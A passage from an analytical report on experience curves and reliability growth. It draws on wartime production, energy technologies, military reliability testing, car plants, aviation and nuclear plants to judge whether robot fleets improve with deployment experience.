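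Nordhaus then applied the method to real data for the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2007. Cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.28, or a plausible learning rate of 18%. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, which would mean that each doubling of output cuts costs by 77%. He also estimated learning for 34 industries, and only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The estimates with and without a time trend had almost no correlation (0.009). Data this broad are poorly suited to detecting factory learning, so these results don't rule it out, but they do show that a plausible learning rate can depend entirely on leaving time out of the equation.

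Research spending is another possible cause of falling costs. According to Lafond and colleagues, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) found that, among individual products at a large chemicals company, those whose costs followed output most closely were the ones with dedicated research projects to improve the production process. Their explanation is that a firm expects to sell a lot of a product it already makes in quantity, so it has more reason to pay for research that makes each unit cheaper. Output still matters in this account, but mainly as a signal of future sales. A government that ordered a large one-off batch might therefore get much less cost reduction than the experience curve predicts.

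Technologies can also improve before anyone sells them. Funk and Magee (2015), cited in the forecasting study by Lafond and colleagues, found substantial progress in technologies with hardly any production experience. An experience curve that starts with the first commercial unit leaves it out. The laboratories behind that progress may well keep improving the product after sales begin, and some of their work would then be counted as learning from production.

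### What wartime production reveals

To find out how much output itself contributes to falling costs, economists need a case where output changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not follow a smooth trend. American war production between 1940 and 1945 comes close. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders then changed with battlefield needs. A government review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The government may have ordered some cheaper weapons in place of close substitutes, but prices had far less influence on total demand than in ordinary markets.

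Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, one of the cases in the wartime study by Lafond and colleagues, began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously, even when monthly output fell, and formed an approximately straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic axes. The savings therefore did not come simply from running the factory at a higher rate. The case does not separate the effect of experience from that of time, since cumulative output and time both kept increasing.

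For that, Lafond and colleagues compared many products whose output followed different paths. In simplified form, their model is

monthly change in log cost = −a − b × monthly change in log cumulative output

where a is the fall that happens regardless of output. If only time mattered, cost would fall at the same rate whether cumulative output was growing quickly or slowly. If only experience mattered, the fall would slow down in proportion to the growth of cumulative output. Because war production first surged and then levelled off or declined, the data cover both fast and slow growth.

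Lafond and colleagues used the labour-hour and unit-cost series described earlier, together with ten price indices for military contracts. In the version published in 2022, they concluded that production experience and unrelated technological progress contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. As a rough guide, if a product appears to have a learning rate of 20% and experience accounts for half of the exponent, each doubling of output by itself cuts the cost by about 11%.

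The effect of experience varied widely between products, so the even split is only an average. The share credited to experience also includes the effect of anything else that grows with a product's output, such as research on that product, so it does not settle whether Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen were right. Wartime contracts may also have weakened the motive to save money, because the government could renegotiate prices after seeing a firm's actual costs. In a careful study of the B-17 plant, Mishina found that productivity stopped improving when Boeing cut production, and rejected cumulative output as the cause. Lafond and colleagues found that this result did not hold across their much larger dataset.

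Pressure on capacity may explain some of the wartime gains. *Learning by necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that factories facing a surge in demand improved their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism, mainly when they were short of capacity. If managers made these improvements because they had more orders than they could fill, a factory with the same cumulative output but no backlog would have improved less.

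Analysts can easily mistake investment for learning, as they did with the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. An influential 1965 study by Leonard Rapping attributed the steep fall in labour per ship to what workers and yards had learned from building them, and economists then treated the case as a classic example of learning by doing. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) used National Archives records of how much the yards had invested in equipment and how well the ships were built. According to a study of wartime production by Lafond and colleagues, Thompson's results showed that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from more capital.

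Suppose a shipyard's labour per ship falls by 20% with each doubling of output. If the yard also buys enough cranes and welding equipment with each doubling to cut labour by 12%, experience accounts for a reduction of only about 9%. An analyst with data only on ships and hours would credit experience with the full 20%. Thompson also found that some of the apparent productivity gain came from lower quality. Similarly, a robot company could make its robots work more slowly, which might reduce failures per attempt without making the robots more capable.

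### What a robot fleet would have to show

A robot company's failure rate could easily follow an experience curve for reasons unrelated to its fleet. If better models, trained on data from elsewhere, halve the failure rate every year, a company whose total robot-hours double every six months will show a learning rate of 29%. A rival that uses the same models but doubles its hours only once a year will show 50%, so it will appear to learn much faster, although neither company has learned anything from deployment.

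Robot developers can repeat past training with one factor changed, which aircraft makers could not do with past production. They can train last year's model on this year's data, or this year's model on last year's data, and test every version on the same tasks. In the invented results below, the fleet's total experience grew from 10,000 to 160,000 robot-hours, or four doublings, while the company also moved to a better model and used more compute.

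| Failures per 100 attempts | Trained on the first 10,000 hours | Trained on all 160,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model and compute | 8 | 6 |
| This year's model and compute | 4 | 3 |

The company's public record would show failures falling from 8 to 3, an apparent learning rate of 22%. With the model and compute held fixed, the extra fleet data cut failures by only a quarter, a learning rate of 7%. The new model and compute halved them. Real results may be harder to separate, because a larger model can often make better use of more data. If the bottom row went from 4 to 2, some of the gain would depend on having both the larger model and the extra data, and there would be no single correct way to divide it between them.

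The company would also have to show that the data needed to come from deployment. It could have paid people to operate robots in a test building for 150,000 hours, or generated practice in simulation. If that would have helped just as much, the experiment shows that robot data is valuable, whether or not it comes from deployment. The case for deployment is stronger if data from customers reduces failures more than the same number of hours from a test building.

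Outside researchers rarely have access to this kind of experiment, so they would need evidence more like the wartime evidence. A parts shortage or a regulator's order might halve a fleet's hours for reasons unrelated to how well the robots work. If deployment is driving the improvement, progress should slow after the usual delay for collecting data and retraining the model. If progress continues at the old pace, better models or more compute are probably responsible. An expansion that follows a good software update is much weaker evidence, because the improvement may have caused the expansion.

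Detailed records would help separate the effects of time and experience. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of car factory defects by Levitt and co-authors, in which weekly data gave contradictory results for time and experience but a larger set of daily data did not. A robot company can record every attempt, along with the software version, the task, the robot's speed and any help from a person. It could also leave recordings of some randomly chosen tasks out of training for a few months and check whether the remaining tasks improve more. Comparing busy sites with quiet ones would show less, because both receive the same updates to a shared model.

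Deployment may still help a company in ways that would appear in these experiments as effects of compute. Revenue from working robots can pay for a larger training run, and a growing customer base can persuade investors to fund one, much as expected sales justified research at the chemicals company. An investor might reasonably count this as a benefit of deployment, but it would give the company little advantage over a rival that could raise the same money without a fleet.

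## How much do learning rates vary, and how well do they forecast?

An experience curve can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows why it holds, as long as its slope is stable and well estimated. Slopes vary widely between products, and estimating one well takes many years of data. Researchers have tested the method by making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next. They have also shown how to calculate a forecast's likely error, which is especially large for a technology with a short record, such as robots that learn from deployment.

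### The spread of learning rates

In the best-known survey, Dutton and Thomas (1984) collected more than 100 learning rates for individual manufacturing firms from 22 field studies. McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2001), in *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies*, put the median of those rates at 19–20%. The median in their own 26 datasets, on products ranging from gas pipelines to pocket calculators, was 16–17%. Their rates ranged from −11%, for the price of gas-fired power plants between 1981 and 1991, to 37%, for the energy lost in direct-current converters. A negative learning rate means the cost or price rose as experience grew.

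Early buyers pay much more in total if the learning rate is 10% rather than 20%. McDonald and Schrattenholzer give the example of a power technology that costs 2,000 dollars per kilowatt and must reach 1,000 to compete. At a learning rate of 20%, buyers must install 9 gigawatts before the cost falls that far, and they pay 2 billion dollars more than they would for a competitive technology. At 10%, they must install 96 gigawatts and pay an extra 16 billion.

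The 51 products in the forecasting study by Lafond and colleagues have a much higher median learning rate, 34%. Many are chemicals whose output grew slowly, which pushes up the learning rate, as it did for isopropyl alcohol. The study's method also raises the rates, because it includes an estimate of how much each industry had produced before its records began. For slow-growing products this estimate is large, which makes later gains in experience look smaller.

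None of those 51 products has a negative rate, because the researchers started from a list that already left out technologies without clear improvement. Farmer and Lafond compiled that list for *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) by starting with 66 technologies and dropping 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, among them gasoline, corn and cane sugar. Two of the 13, crude oil and nuclear electricity, got more expensive on average.

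| Collection | What it covers | Median learning rate | Range | Share near zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutton and Thomas | Over 100 rates for manufacturing firms | 19–20% | Includes at least one negative rate | No figure given |
| McDonald and Schrattenholzer | 26 energy-related datasets | 16–17% | −11% to 37% | 3 of 26 below 5%, one of them negative |
| Farmer and Lafond | 66 technologies | Measures change per year, not per doubling | Not comparable | 13 of 66 with no significant improvement |
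| Lafond and colleagues | 51 of the technologies that improved | 34% | 5% to 86% | None, because of how they chose the list |

*Learning Curves* (2011) also reports wide variation in learning rates between firms in the same industry and between units of the same firm. The rate depends on the unit of output too, as it did for memory chips. For wind power, McDonald and Schrattenholzer collected estimates of 4% to 17% for the cost or price of a kilowatt of turbine capacity, and 18% to 32% for the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Better sites and taller turbines produce more electricity per kilowatt, so the cost per kilowatt-hour reflects improvements that the cost per kilowatt does not. Robots would have the same problem, since the cost of a machine and the cost of a finished job could fall at very different rates.

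A technology's learning rate can change over time. Gas turbines had a rate of 22% between 1958 and 1963, but only about 10% between 1963 and 1980. Some energy modellers therefore assume lower rates for mature technologies. Learning rates measured from prices can also change during a shake-out, when new competitors force prices down. For solar modules in Europe, the International Energy Agency estimated a price learning rate of 16% before a shake-out, 47% during it and 21% afterwards.

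### Why some products learn faster than others

Seven of McDonald and Schrattenholzer's datasets cover mass-produced goods: solar modules (two series), calculators, laser diodes, compact fluorescent lamps, air conditioners and the Model T Ford. Their median learning rate is 20%. Another seven cover whole power plants (coal, lignite, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric), and their median is just under 8%.

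A likely reason is that a factory repeats the same steps many times a day, so its engineers can find a mistake cheaply and fix it for all later units. A large power plant takes years to build, and the next one may have a different site, regulator and crew, so what the first crew learned may not apply. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) makes a similar distinction, sorting energy technologies by design complexity and by how far suppliers must adapt each unit to its user. The search models described earlier also suggest slower learning for complex plants, because a change to one part tends to disturb many others.

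The pattern has many exceptions. Air conditioners had a learning rate of only 10%, while two of the three series for gas-fired plants show rates of 26% and 34%. The 34% series covers costs from 1984 to 1994, while the −11% series covers prices for the same type of plant over many of the same years. McDonald and Schrattenholzer suggest that a few suppliers may have been able to keep prices up. Robots could fit either end of the pattern. A standard model that needs no custom setup is like a calculator, but an industrial robot that an engineer has to fit into one customer's production line is more like a power plant.

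Nuclear power is the usual example of negative learning. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose two- or threefold while solar modules became thousands of times cheaper. *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (Grubler, 2010) found that reactors also became more expensive in France, where conditions looked ideal because a single state utility built a series of standardised designs. Later researchers disputed how far this generalises. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used the French audit office's figures and found a milder increase in France, with some savings when builders repeated the same reactor model. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs had fallen in South Korea. McDonald and Schrattenholzer's data for the mostly rich countries of the OECD also show a positive learning rate for nuclear plants, though only 5.8%.

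Some of the increase in cost paid for safer plants. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, so a plant built in 1985 is in effect a different product from one built in 1965. Robots could also become more expensive if regulators demand more of them as fleets grow.

The negative learning rate in Dutton and Thomas's collection is for Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. McDonald and Schrattenholzer regard this case as good evidence that firms lose knowledge they stop using. Cumulative production can't reflect this loss because it never goes down.

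### How researchers test forecasts on the past

A curve that fits past data well may still forecast badly. Researchers, including Lafond and colleagues, therefore use hindcasting, which means choosing a past date and forecasting what came next using only the data available by then.

1. Choose a product and a year, and ignore everything that happened after that year.
2. Estimate the experience exponent from the five most recent yearly changes in cost and cumulative output, which takes six years of data.
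3. Start from the last known cost and forecast the cost in each later year.
4. Compare each forecast with the actual cost and record the error.
5. Move forward one year and repeat until the data run out, then do the same for every other product.

Forecast errors are larger for volatile products, such as memory chips, than for steady ones. Lafond and colleagues therefore divide each error by the size expected for that product, so that they can pool the results and check whether the errors are about as large as the theory predicts.

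The expected size comes from a short formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly surprises in the logarithm of cost, m the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster has, and t the number of years ahead. If experience grows at a steady rate, then

expected squared error = σ² · (t + t²/m)

The error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast cost. The first term, t, comes from future shocks. In the model, each year adds a new shock that carries over into all later years, so the shocks' variances add up. The second term comes from misjudging the trend. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of σ²/m, and an error in the yearly trend is t times as large after t years, so its variance is t² times as large.

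For five past changes and a ten-year horizon, the sum is 10 + 100/5, or 30, so the typical error is σ times the square root of 30, or about 5.5σ. Solar modules have a σ of 0.145, so the typical error is 0.79 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of 2.2. If the forecast is 10 cents per watt, a typical miss would put the real price at about 4.5 or 22 cents, and the miss would be larger about a third of the time.

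| Past yearly changes (m) | Years ahead (t) | From future shocks | From misjudging the trend | Total | Typical error at solar's σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | Factor of 4.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | Factor of 1.7 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record goes back, and beyond that point the error from not knowing the trend is larger. The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same record. Farmer and Lafond show that with only five changes, this doubles the expected ratio of squared error to the estimated σ².

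### What this means for a young technology

By the same reasoning, a short record gives only a rough estimate of the learning rate. For a product with the same volatility, output growth and true learning rate (23%) as solar, an estimate from five yearly changes would typically fall between 11% and 33%. Most of the chemical series in these collections cover fewer than 20 years, so some of the spread in published learning rates is probably noise.

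Young technologies are also likely to have a larger σ. Farmer and Lafond found that products that improve faster fluctuate more, with σ equal to roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. Suppose a robot's cost has fallen by 26% a year for five years. If the trend continued for another ten years, the cost would fall twentyfold. By their rule σ would be about 0.25, so the typical range runs from a fivefold fall to a nearly eightyfold one. A robot that costs $100,000 today would then cost between about $1,300 and $20,000.

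A planned expansion widens the range further. If a company's cumulative output doubles twice as often as it did in the past, any error in the exponent applies to twice as many doublings. The second term in the formula quadruples, so with five past changes and a ten-year forecast, the total rises from 30 to 90. Faster growth lowers the expected cost, but it also makes the forecast depend more on an exponent the company measured at a much smaller scale.

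### Experience or the calendar?

Forecasters can also use a Moore's-law model, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared it with Wright's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to all the data before a given year and collected 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

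A sixth formula, which combines output and time, fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and erratic errors, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Nordhaus got implausible learning rates from the same combination.

Lafond and colleagues also found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though their test favored Wright's law by using the actual future growth of cumulative output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. They report that Alberth, by contrast, found the experience curve far superior to a time trend. He measured forecast horizons in doublings of output instead of years.

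In *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, an earlier version of that work, Alberth (2006) found little bias in the forecasts when he measured errors in logarithms, but found them too optimistic in money terms. Suppose the forecast is $100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200. The errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, but the average cost is $125. An investor who budgets for the central forecast will therefore overspend on average, and by more when the range of possible costs is wider.

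### The record in energy

Energy forecasters have made large errors in both directions. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, argue that most energy-economy models had overestimated the costs of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. They used the hindcasting results to make probability forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), and concluded that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

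Underestimating the deployment of renewables and overestimating their price are mistakes that reinforce each other. A modeller who expects slow deployment will forecast too high a price even with the right learning rate, and the high price then seems to justify the slow deployment. A forecast of robot costs could be too high for the same reason, or too low if the modeller assumes an enormous fleet.

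According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Meng and colleagues compared expert judgement in 2021 with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, using six energy technologies whose later costs they knew. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs fell. Six technologies from one sector are a small sample, and they may have shared favourable conditions, such as strong government support. Still, the result shows that a method with little average bias across dozens of products can be wrong in the same direction for a whole industry.

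### The missing failures

Researchers built these collections from whatever data they could find. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of uninterrupted price and production data, which rules out products that didn't stay on the market that long. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which was then promoting the experience curve to its clients. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias and think it almost certainly affected the early estimates of 20% too. Alberth acknowledges a similar bias, since all of his technologies had achieved some success.

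A product with a low learning rate stays expensive, sells few units and may disappear before anyone compiles its cost data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new technologies have learning rates spread evenly between −10% and 40%, and that only those with rates of at least 10% survive long enough to enter a dataset. The median in the dataset would be 25%, compared with 15% for all the technologies.

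Hindcasting has a related weakness, because Farmer and Lafond looked at each technology's full history and dropped the 13 without clear improvement before testing forecasts on the rest. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which ones to drop. The published errors therefore measure how well the method works for technologies that turned out to improve. For the others, a forecaster who saw costs fall in the first few years would have extended a trend that did not last.

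Poor data could bias the results the other way. Farmer and Lafond's data include products such as television sets, with no adjustment for their enormous improvements in quality, and they expect better data to make the forecasts more accurate. They also found that the basic results held when they removed various series. But removing series cannot show the effect of leaving out products that never had one, and a new kind of robot may turn out to be such a product.

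## Do reliability and quality improve with experience the way cost does?

Engineers have plotted failures against hours of use since the 1960s, mostly for military equipment, and many of their curves have the same form as the experience curve. They use the term reliability growth for the fall in a system's failure rate as people find faults in use and fix them. It is the closest historical parallel to a robot fleet that learns from its mistakes. Car plants, airlines and nuclear power stations have also recorded how defects, accidents and lost output changed over time.

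### Duane's curve

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, studied five kinds of system that were still in development, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each he divided all the failures so far by all the operating hours so far. As Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported, very different systems improved at remarkably similar rates. In symbols,

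C(T) = N(T) / T = k · T^(−a)

where T is the total test time, N(T) is the number of failures up to then, C(T) is the cumulative failure rate and k is a constant. The exponent a plays the part that b plays for cost, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−a). An exponent of 0.3 means that the failure rate falls by 19% with each doubling of test time, and 0.5 means 29%.

C(T) is an average over the whole test, including the bad early hours. The failure rate at time T comes from differentiating N(T) = k · T^(1−a), which gives

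current failure rate = (1 − a) · k · T^(−a)

On logarithmic axes, this line is parallel to the first but below it. With a = 0.4, the machine's current failure rate is 60% of its average rate to date.

Small changes in *a* make a large difference to the amount of testing needed. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British guide to reliability and maintainability, gives the example of a machine that has averaged 60 hours between failures after its first 100 hours of testing. To reach 600 hours between failures, it needs about 9,000 hours of testing if *a* is 0.4, but only 7,600 if *a* is 0.41. If *a* is 0.6, it needs 1,000 hours. If *a* is 0.1, even 10,000 hours of testing only raise the time between failures to just over 100 hours.

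Duane drew lines through points and had no way to say how far chance might have moved them. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), supplied one. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events whose expected rate changes with test time:

expected failure rate = λ · β · T^(β−1)

Here λ sets the scale and β equals 1 − a. Reliability improves if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and gets worse if β is above 1. The model specifies how random the failures are, so analysts can put an error range on the slope. As a rule of thumb, the uncertainty in β is about β divided by the square root of the number of failures. As with cost, a short record leaves the slope very uncertain. In the British manual's example, the expected number of failures in a 6,000-hour test at a = 0.4 is only 16, so the estimate of a would typically fall between 0.25 and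 0.55, which is a learning rate of 16% to 32%.

Duane thought a was about 0.5 for everything. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) calls that unrealistic and lists what past programmes achieved.

| Systems or conditions | Exponent a | Learning rate for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Systems measured in hours or miles, US programmes | 0.34 on average, range 0.23–0.53 | 21%, range 15–31% |
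| Missiles and other one-shot systems, US programmes | Median 0.47, range 0.27–0.64 | 28%, range 17–36% |
| Usual range in the British manual | 0.35–0.5 | 22–29% |
| Little attention to reliability | 0.1 | 7% |
| Vigorous testing with quick fixes | 0.6 | 34% |

These rates are close to the roughly 20% typical of manufacturing cost. However, they come from programmes designed to find faults, and the last two rows suggest that the exponent depends heavily on effort.

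### Who does the improving

Use alone does not make a machine more reliable. The Department of Defense distinguishes a repair, which puts in an identical part and leaves the machine as likely to fail as before, from a fix, which changes the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the machine. Only fixes improve reliability, and they require engineers to see the failure, trace its cause, agree on a change, make it and test again.

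Engineers also leave some faults alone, often because the faulty part is a bought-in component, and their fixes rarely remove a fault completely. This puts a ceiling on reliability. If s is the share of the initial failure rate that engineers try to fix, and d is the average fraction that a fix removes, then

longest achievable time between failures = starting time ÷ (1 − s · d)

The handbook's historical average for d is 0.70, and it suggests that s should be at least 0.90 and often near 0.95. With s at 0.95 and d at 0.70, the time between failures can triple at most, however long the testing lasts. The programmes behind the handbook achieved a similar gain. Their systems' initial time between failures averaged 30% of its mature value, and most systems improved between about twofold and sevenfold.

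A robot that must go from dropping one item in 100 to one in 10,000 needs a hundredfold gain. Duane's line never levels off, so it would eventually reach that, but a single round of fixes would not, by the handbook's arithmetic. Robot developers might do better by fixing the same fault repeatedly, and the handbook notes that software fixes may work better than average. Retraining on recorded failures is a software fix that a company can repeat every month. But the ceiling formula assumes that fixes introduce no new faults, which retraining a large network does not guarantee.

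### Whether the line stays straight

Duane's straight line may partly reflect his use of cumulative failure rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot fails 100 times in its first 1,000 hours, and that its engineers then make their last improvements, after which it fails once every 100 hours. Its cumulative failure rate is 0.1 per hour after 1,000 hours, 0.055 after 2,000, about 0.033 after 4,000 and 0.021 after 8,000. Those figures imply learning rates of 35% to 45%, even though the robot stopped improving after the first 1,000 hours. A company that reports its lifetime average can therefore appear to improve for years after improvement has stopped. The failure rate over the latest few months is a better measure of current progress.

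*Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, by the NASA engineer Jones, reports something like this in real tests. Jones collected 14 sets of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks. In four of them, the cumulative failure rate rose to between two and five times its initial value. Nine of the other ten fitted a pattern in which the failure rate falls briefly and then stays constant, unlike Duane's. The early phase lasted for about six failures on average, and usually for a quarter to a half of the test.

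His evidence has weaknesses. He takes the initial rate from the time of the first failure, which depends mostly on luck, and he assumes that the last value in each series is the floor, which builds some of the levelling-off into the fit. Some of the tests may also have been meant only to measure reliability, not to improve it. But his results are consistent with the ceiling in the handbook's formula, and other engineers have found bends too. Jaaskelainen (1982), who worked for Nokia's electronics business, showed that if each round of testing cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, the points on Duane's chart form a curve.

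The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) accepts reliability growth models for planning a test and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them to predict future reliability without thorough validation, and it expects validation to show that they fail beyond the very near future. One reason is that time on test often predicts reliability poorly. Another is that a failure rate depends on the conditions in which engineers measure it. A system tested first in the cold and then in the heat may appear to get worse even after engineers have fixed several faults, and a new software module can hide improvements in the old ones.

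### Defects in a car plant

Learning is easier to measure in factories than in field tests, because the same people do nearly the same job every day. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*) studied a year of detailed records from a large carmaker's assembly plant. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line, installed new machines and made teams responsible for groups of tasks, so the workers were almost starting again, which made it a good time to measure learning. The economists began their count in the first week the plant built more than 100 cars.

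Eight weeks later the average number of defects per car had fallen by more than 80%, according to Chicago Booth's account of the study, and after that the gains were much smaller. An experience exponent of 0.3 would produce a fall of about that size if cumulative output grew 200-fold in those weeks, for example from 100 cars to 20,000. If cumulative output grew less than that, the curve would be steeper. Any experience curve would show a similar slowdown afterwards.

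The second shift's defect rates suggest that much of the learning did not depend on individual workers' skill. That shift started seven weeks after the first, with workers who had watched the line for a week and were probably less experienced, since senior staff tended to choose the earlier shift. Yet they began with far fewer defects than the first shift had at its start, and their defect rate stayed lower for the rest of the year. Defects also rose only slightly when regular workers were absent.

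The plant had a system for turning experience into changes or, in the language of reliability growth, for finding faults and fixing them. When an operation went wrong, the team wrote the problem on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round to decide with the workers what to fix. They might move a tool or reorder some steps. The whole plant kept the benefit of these changes, which explains why Levitt and colleagues found that the workers retained little of the knowledge, although most of it had come through them.

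Two other results bear on robots. The worst 20% of stations caused 90% of the defects, and the same stations had problems on both shifts, so the defects came more from the job than from the worker. Learning also carried over poorly to new products. When the plant later introduced two more variants of the car on the same platform, each started with a very high defect rate, and defects on the existing cars rose temporarily because the new ones took up managers' attention. Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Responses to Product Cycles*, found the same spike in defects at another carmaker whenever a new model arrived. That firm responded by training junior staff in problem-solving and promoting some of them.

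### Aircraft and reactors in service

Air travel has become much safer over decades of use. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, an improvement of about 7% a year. IATA, the airlines' trade body, counts accidents of all kinds. It reports one for every 456,000 flights in 2011–15 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–24, a slightly slower annual improvement.

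If the total number of flights ever made grew by 5% a year (an assumed figure), a 7% annual fall in risk would give an exponent of about 1.5 and a learning rate of 64%. That is far above the usual range for factories or weapons testing, and is probably too high for the same reason as the rate for isopropyl alcohol, whose cost fell steadily while its output grew slowly. Much of what made flying safer was new technology that arrived over time. Jet engines failed less often than the piston engines they replaced, and later airliners had better instruments and automation.

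Regulation is harder to classify. In the 1970s, American regulators required airlines to fit alarms that warn pilots of rising ground, and around 1990 they required collision-avoidance equipment. Both rules followed crashes that investigators had traced to those dangers. The rules served as the fixing step of reliability growth and applied each lesson to every airline at once. It is not possible to tell from accident rates alone how much of the fall came from new aircraft and how much from lessons like these, because airlines adopted both over the same period.

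American nuclear plants make the comparison easier because utilities placed almost no lasting orders after the 1970s and kept running old designs. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the plants' capacity factor, which is their output as a share of the maximum possible, was about 56% in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and 91% in 2010. The lost output is the equivalent of a failure rate, and it fell from about 44% in 1980 to 9% in 2010.

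Those gains did not follow operating experience. By a rough count, American reactors had run for a total of 600 years by 1980, 1,600 by 1990 and 2,600 by 2000. Experience therefore doubled nearly one and a half times in the 1980s, but lost output fell by only 17% per doubling. In the 1990s experience grew by well under one doubling, yet lost output fell at a rate equivalent to more than 70% per doubling.

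The jump came from causes other than new designs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators ordered changes that kept many plants shut for long periods in the 1980s. In the 1990s operators learned to refuel much faster, and several states opened their electricity markets to competition, so an idle reactor cost its owner money. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that competition, and the sale of plants to a few specialist companies, raised operating performance by about 10%. Before competition, owners had plenty of experience but less reason to use it. Some of the worst plants also closed, which raised the average without improving any reactor.

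### Success rates and failure rates

Robot developers usually report success rates, which cannot follow an experience curve for long because they cannot exceed 100%. A 60% success rate that rose by a tenth of its value with every doubling of experience would pass 100% at the sixth doubling. Failure rates avoid this problem because they can keep falling by the same percentage with each doubling without ever reaching zero.

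Progress looks larger when measured by failures than by successes. When a success rate rises nine points, from 90% to 99%, failures fall tenfold, from 100 per 1,000 attempts to 10. The number of doublings of experience this takes is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of 1 ÷ (1 − learning rate), which gives 10.3 doublings at a learning rate of 20% and 6.5 at 30%.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Doublings since the row above, at 20% | Doublings since the row above, at 30% |
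|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | | |
| 90% | 100 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

The first step raises the success rate by 40 points and takes fewer doublings of experience than the last step, which raises it by less than one point. Someone who extrapolates from the first step will expect a finished product too soon.

The failure rate also has an upper limit, since a robot cannot fail more than 100% of the time. A robot that improves from 5% success to 20% has quadrupled its successes, but its failures have fallen by only 16%. The form therefore suits tasks that the robot can already do most of the time, and a learning rate measured on a robot that mostly fails is a poor guide to how it will improve later. Small tests add noise. A robot with a true success rate of 95% will complete 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time, and one at 99% will do so about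 82% of the time. A perfect score over 20 attempts is therefore weak evidence of which robot was tested, even though the better one fails one-fifth as often.

### Capability has no agreed unit

Reliability applies to jobs a robot already does, but buyers also want robots that can do new jobs. New jobs have no natural unit comparable to the watt, so developers have tried several substitutes.

The simplest measure is a count of tasks. Google trained its robot model RT-1 on more than 700 instructions, but most of them combined a few actions, such as picking something up or moving it, with different objects. Another developer could count the same set as ten skills. A fixed list helps because everyone then counts the same way. Stanford researchers built one of 1,000 household activities, partly from a survey of what people wanted robots to do. But a score on a fixed list is still a success rate,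 so it can't rise above 100%, and it doesn't measure performance on tasks outside the list.

Self-driving companies can instead report the area or the kinds of road where their cars are allowed to operate. These measures have units, but a square mile of desert suburb is easier to drive in than a square mile of an old city centre.

A more promising measure would be the hours of practice a robot needs to do an unfamiliar task at a set success rate, such as 99%. If each new task took fewer hours than the last, that would be a real experience curve for capability, though the result would still depend on the choice and order of tasks. Factory records give only modest grounds for optimism, since the car plant's new variants started with high defect rates despite their shared platform, and chipmakers mostly had to learn to make each new generation of memory chip from scratch.

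## How does robot performance improve with more hours of data?

To find out how much extra data helps, robot researchers train copies of the same model on different amounts of it. Suppose they have 1,000 demonstrations, each a recording of a person steering a robot arm through a task. They train one copy of a model to imitate 100 of them, another to imitate 300 and a third to imitate all 1,000, then give the three copies the same test. The curve through the results is a scaling law, a fitted power law that relates a model's error to its training data, its size or the computing power spent on training it. It usually takes the form

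error = E∞ + A · D^(−α)

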